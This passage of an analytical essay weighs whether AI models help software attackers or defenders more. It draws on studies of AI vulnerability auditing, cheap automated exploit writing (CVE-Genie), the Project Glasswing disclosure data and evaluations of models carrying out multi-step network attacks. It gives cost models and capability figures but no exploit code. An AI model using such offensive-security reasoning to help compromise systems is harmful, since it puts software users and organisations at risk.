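Neither of Stringhini's studies compared how much AI helps attackers and defenders. In the first, nobody asked a model to attack anything, and the second involved no human attackers or defenders. Determining which side gains more would require further assumptions, and most researchers who cite the studies have not tried to do so.

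Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites the 2024 study only to support the point that models are poor at detecting vulnerabilities when they read code without running it. He uses this to help explain why AI finds memory errors most easily, since a crash or a memory checker can confirm them with almost no effort. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, only list the study among existing tests built from labeled code samples. Neither paper infers from it that attackers gain little, or that defenders should give up on AI audits. Sabir and colleagues used the study's test set as a benchmark.

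CVE-Genie has been even less visible in this debate. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that agents make it affordable to attack thousands of targets at once. They don't cite the CVE-Genie study, although an exploit for $2.77 would have supported their argument and Wenbo Guo of the University of California, Santa Barbara, is an author of both papers. Guo also led the 2025 analysis with Potter, but its conclusions are theirs and their coauthors', not Stringhini's. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, mentions neither of Stringhini's studies in its overview of AI in finding, fixing and exploiting flaws.

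The case for inferring low attacker uplift from unreliable auditing is weaker than it looks, and so is the case for inferring high attacker uplift from cheap exploits.

### What a bad auditor is worth to an attacker

Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable. An AI auditor flags 80 percent of the vulnerable functions and 30 percent of the safe ones. It produces 8 true reports and 297 false ones, so fewer than 3 in 100 reports are correct. A developer would probably stop using it, and one might expect an attacker to do the same.

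But without the tool, the attacker would have to search all the code himself. If *k* of *N* functions are vulnerable and he reads them in random order, he has to read (*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1) functions on average to reach the first vulnerable one. He would read 91 functions without the tool and 34 if he read only the flagged ones. The tool therefore reduces the number of functions he has to read by more than 60 percent, even though 97 percent of its reports are wrong. A developer who wants to find all 8 flagged flaws has to read all 305 reports, and would still miss 2 flaws in the code that the tool did not flag.

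This assumes that the attacker can tell which flaws on the list are real. A beginner who can't would get little from it, so the list mostly helps people who already have some skill.

Now suppose an agent can check each report automatically for a dollar, by building the program and trying to trigger the suspected flaw, and that it confirms 6 of the 8 real flaws and none of the false ones. Checking the whole list costs $305, or about $51 per confirmed flaw. An attacker who stops at the first confirmed flaw pays about $44 on average. The developer no longer has to read 297 false reports, which is perhaps the best reason for defenders to want such tools.

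The developer still has much more to do than the attacker, though. The attacker already has a working exploit, while the developer has to write, test and release six patches, which every user then has to install. Verification has removed the bottleneck in sorting reports but not the one in patching. Four flaws also remain, two that the auditor missed and two that the agent failed to confirm.

How much of this applies to real software depends on the type of flaw. Memory errors are the easiest to confirm. According to Mosk, they made up 17 percent of the vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and September 2026, and 36 percent of those in products from the large firms he studied, which write much of their code in languages that don't manage memory automatically. No standard test exists for a missing permission check, so attackers and defenders both face something closer to the 305 unsorted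 reports.

Exploits can also help developers check a repair, but CSET warns against blocking the exploit without fixing the flaw. A patch may stop the one attack that the developer tested and leave the software open to others.

### What a cheap exploit is worth to an attacker

CVE-Genie's 428 exploits would help attackers less than they first appear to, because 197 of them are for flaws that already had a public proof of concept, which an attacker could have copied for free. A skilled person could also have written the other 231, but more slowly and at greater expense. The agents would save such a person labor, which matters most if writing exploits was what held them back.

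Mosk followed vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, there was public evidence of attacks on only 1.4 to 2.4 percent of them, depending on the group of firms. In products from the large firms he studied, 57 percent of the attacked vulnerabilities were already under attack when they became public. A system that starts from a CVE entry would have come too late to help with those.

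The percentages may be low because attackers already had more flaws than they needed, in which case more exploits would change little. Another possible explanation is that the remaining flaws weren't worth the trouble of exploiting, and cheaper exploits could then change a great deal. Zhuo and colleagues favor the second explanation. They describe a criminal who wants money, has access to good AI agents, and is short mainly of human labor. This criminal used to concentrate on widely used software because a custom exploit for an obscure program cost more than it would bring in, but agents make obscure programs worth attacking too.

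An attempted attack is profitable on average when *pV* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of a successful attack, and *C* is the cost of an attempt. If an attempt costs $3 and a success is worth $1,000, the attacker breaks even with three successes per thousand attempts. An agent that nearly always fails can therefore still be profitable, so criminals can use tools with error rates that developers would find unacceptable.

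The $3 leaves out most of the costs of a crime, however. The attacker must also find someone who runs the vulnerable version, get past any other defenses, turn the access into money, and avoid arrest. The sqlparse exploit only crashes a program, so probably few people would pay much for it. Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that attackers will avoid unreliable tools because they need stealth, and reply that early phishing kits were unreliable too but still made money. This reply is fair for mass attacks on poorly monitored systems, but less convincing for attacks on a bank, where a thousand failed attempts would presumably attract attention.

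Slow patching makes any exploit more valuable but makes AI's speed less important. Hospital systems take 471 days on average to deploy a fix, according to a figure cited by Guo and colleagues. An attacker who needs two weeks to write the exploit by hand still has 457 days to use it. Having AI write it in 20 minutes helps much more against an organization that patches within days. Against the hospital, the bigger change is that AI makes the exploit cheap enough for many more people to afford.

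### The arguments for each side

Guo and colleagues argue that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term. In early 2025, they found that most AI-driven attacks on software were still laboratory demonstrations, while criminals were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people, for example through phishing and faked video calls. Their forecast about software is therefore based mainly on reasoning rather than on attacks seen outside the laboratory.

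Part of the reasoning is that defensive tools also work for attackers. For example, an agent that can install patches automatically could also install malware. Defenders therefore can't easily keep the benefits to themselves, but it doesn't follow that attackers benefit more.

Attackers and defenders differ more clearly in how much an AI's mistakes hurt them. A bad patch can do so much damage that defenders need people to check the AI's work, while attackers can start using a tool that is still unreliable. Guo and colleagues add that the two sides may find different flaws in the same program because AI output is partly random. The defender could then fix a hundred flaws and still miss the one the attacker found. Lang reports that separate groups have found the same flaw at about the same time, which suggests that the two sides' findings sometimes overlap, but nobody seems to have measured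 how often.

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical version of their argument. The chance that an attack succeeds rises with the attacker's spending and falls with the defender's. If an extra dollar spent on attack raises that chance by more than an extra dollar spent on defense lowers it, then equal increases in spending on both sides make successful attacks more likely. The conclusion follows, but the dispute is over whether the condition is true, and Guo and colleagues base it on their earlier arguments rather than estimating it from data. The model also assumes that an undefended system is certain to lose its full value, which makes defense look more worthwhile than it would be for the many systems that nobody attacks.

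Guo and colleagues think the balance may shift toward defenders in the longer term. Developers could get new models before attackers do, automate writing and testing patches, and use AI to prove mathematically that important programs lack certain kinds of flaws. As the easy flaws disappear, each new one would take more effort to find.

CSET makes a similar case for defenders but focuses on catching flaws while the code is being written. Most newly reported vulnerabilities are variants of familiar mistakes, which language models are good at recognizing. CSET also notes that no general method can decide for every possible program whether it contains an exploitable flaw, and better models won't change that. Defenders can make flaws rarer and harder to find, but they can't expect to eliminate them all.

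In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn, who works at CSET, collected nine existing arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, then asked how AI might change each one. He concluded that the field is "too multifaceted for a single answer."

The claim that attackers need only one success seems to contradict the claim that they must get through every layer of defense. Both can be true, since one flaw may be enough to get into a network but not to reach the valuable data. AI helps attackers get in by finding flaws, but it can also watch for unusual activity and help defenders stop them from going further. Stringhini's studies cover only finding flaws and writing exploits, so they leave out most of what Lohn considers, including how well defenders can observe their own networks and recover from an attack.

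Lohn also separates attackers by type, from governments to thrill seekers who run tools written by others. An intelligence agency that employs exploit writers probably gains less from something like CVE-Genie than a criminal who can't write exploits. A single answer for all attackers would hide this difference. "Advantage" could also mean cheaper attacks, more damage, or more power to threaten a rival, and AI could improve some of these for attackers and worsen others.

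### What happened when defenders got the model first

Project Glasswing offers some evidence against these arguments. Mosk studied 13 large organizations that received early access to Mythos Preview, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. He compared the number of vulnerabilities published in their products with the number for 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using its models. The comparison covered the six months before and after the April 2026 launch.

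Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm each month. Disclosures of serious flaws rose at least as fast as the rest, so the firms weren't just reporting trivial bugs. Disclosures of flaws that automatic tests can't confirm rose about as much as disclosures of those they can, which suggests that the benefits extend well beyond memory errors.

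Mosk notes that the research group Epoch AI found a similar spike in serious vulnerabilities among 21 large technology firms. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The Chinese firms used for comparison are smaller and work under different disclosure rules. When Mosk used 26 large firms from outside China instead, the estimated increase was only about 40 percent. But that comparison had to stop in May, when the rise at the Glasswing firms was still growing, because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June. The estimate also reflects everything that came with the program, including up to $100 million in usage credits and presumably some extra effort.

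The flaws that firms found themselves rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, but reports from outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, also roughly tripled. The firms' own discoveries account for only a third to two fifths of the total rise. The eightfold increase in those discoveries is better evidence of the model's effect than the headline figure.

Attackers do not seem to have made use of the extra disclosures. The number of Glasswing vulnerabilities exploited within three months of publication did not change detectably compared with the large non-Chinese firms. The proportion exploited fell, but this does not show that attackers exploited fewer flaws. If attackers use 2 of 100 published flaws and defenders then publish 100 more that nobody attacks, the proportion halves while the number exploited stays the same. Mosk found no drop in the number of flaws already being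 exploited when they were published, so he has no direct evidence that defenders beat attackers to flaws that the attackers would otherwise have used. His data rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall.

He also found no sign of the feared bottleneck in patching. Vendors fixed flaws reported by an outside program about as quickly as before. But he could measure only flaws that had been fixed and disclosed, so his data would miss a long queue of unfixed flaws, as well as users who never install a patch. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month, most of them still undisclosed, while the estimated rise in disclosures is about 470 a month for all 13 organizations.

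The study's largest limitation is that only defenders had the model. It shows that defenders with a head start can find and fix many more flaws without an obvious surge in attacks, which counts against any claim that AI must favor attackers. It can't show what happens when both sides have equally good models. The head start may also be short. Mosk cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. That lag is less than half the time a hospital system takes to deploy a fix.

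### What tests of attacking ability can show

Tests of exploit writing suggest how large the defenders' head start was. Mosk cites results on ExploitBench from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models. Mythos Preview achieved 57 percent of the attack goals, compared with 41 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21 percent for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since got a perfect score, so that lead didn't last. Such scores don't show whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from what the models can do.

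Evidence from real attacks has a different weakness. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI companies have seen criminals and government-linked groups using AI to assist their operations. This shows that attackers find the tools worth using, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without them.

In April 2026, as Mosk reports, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from scouting the network to taking it over. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

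This test covered much more of an attack than CVE-Genie did, since the model had to move through a network and not just trigger one known flaw. But the institute ran it on a network that nobody was defending, and a company that used the same model to monitor its systems might fare much better.
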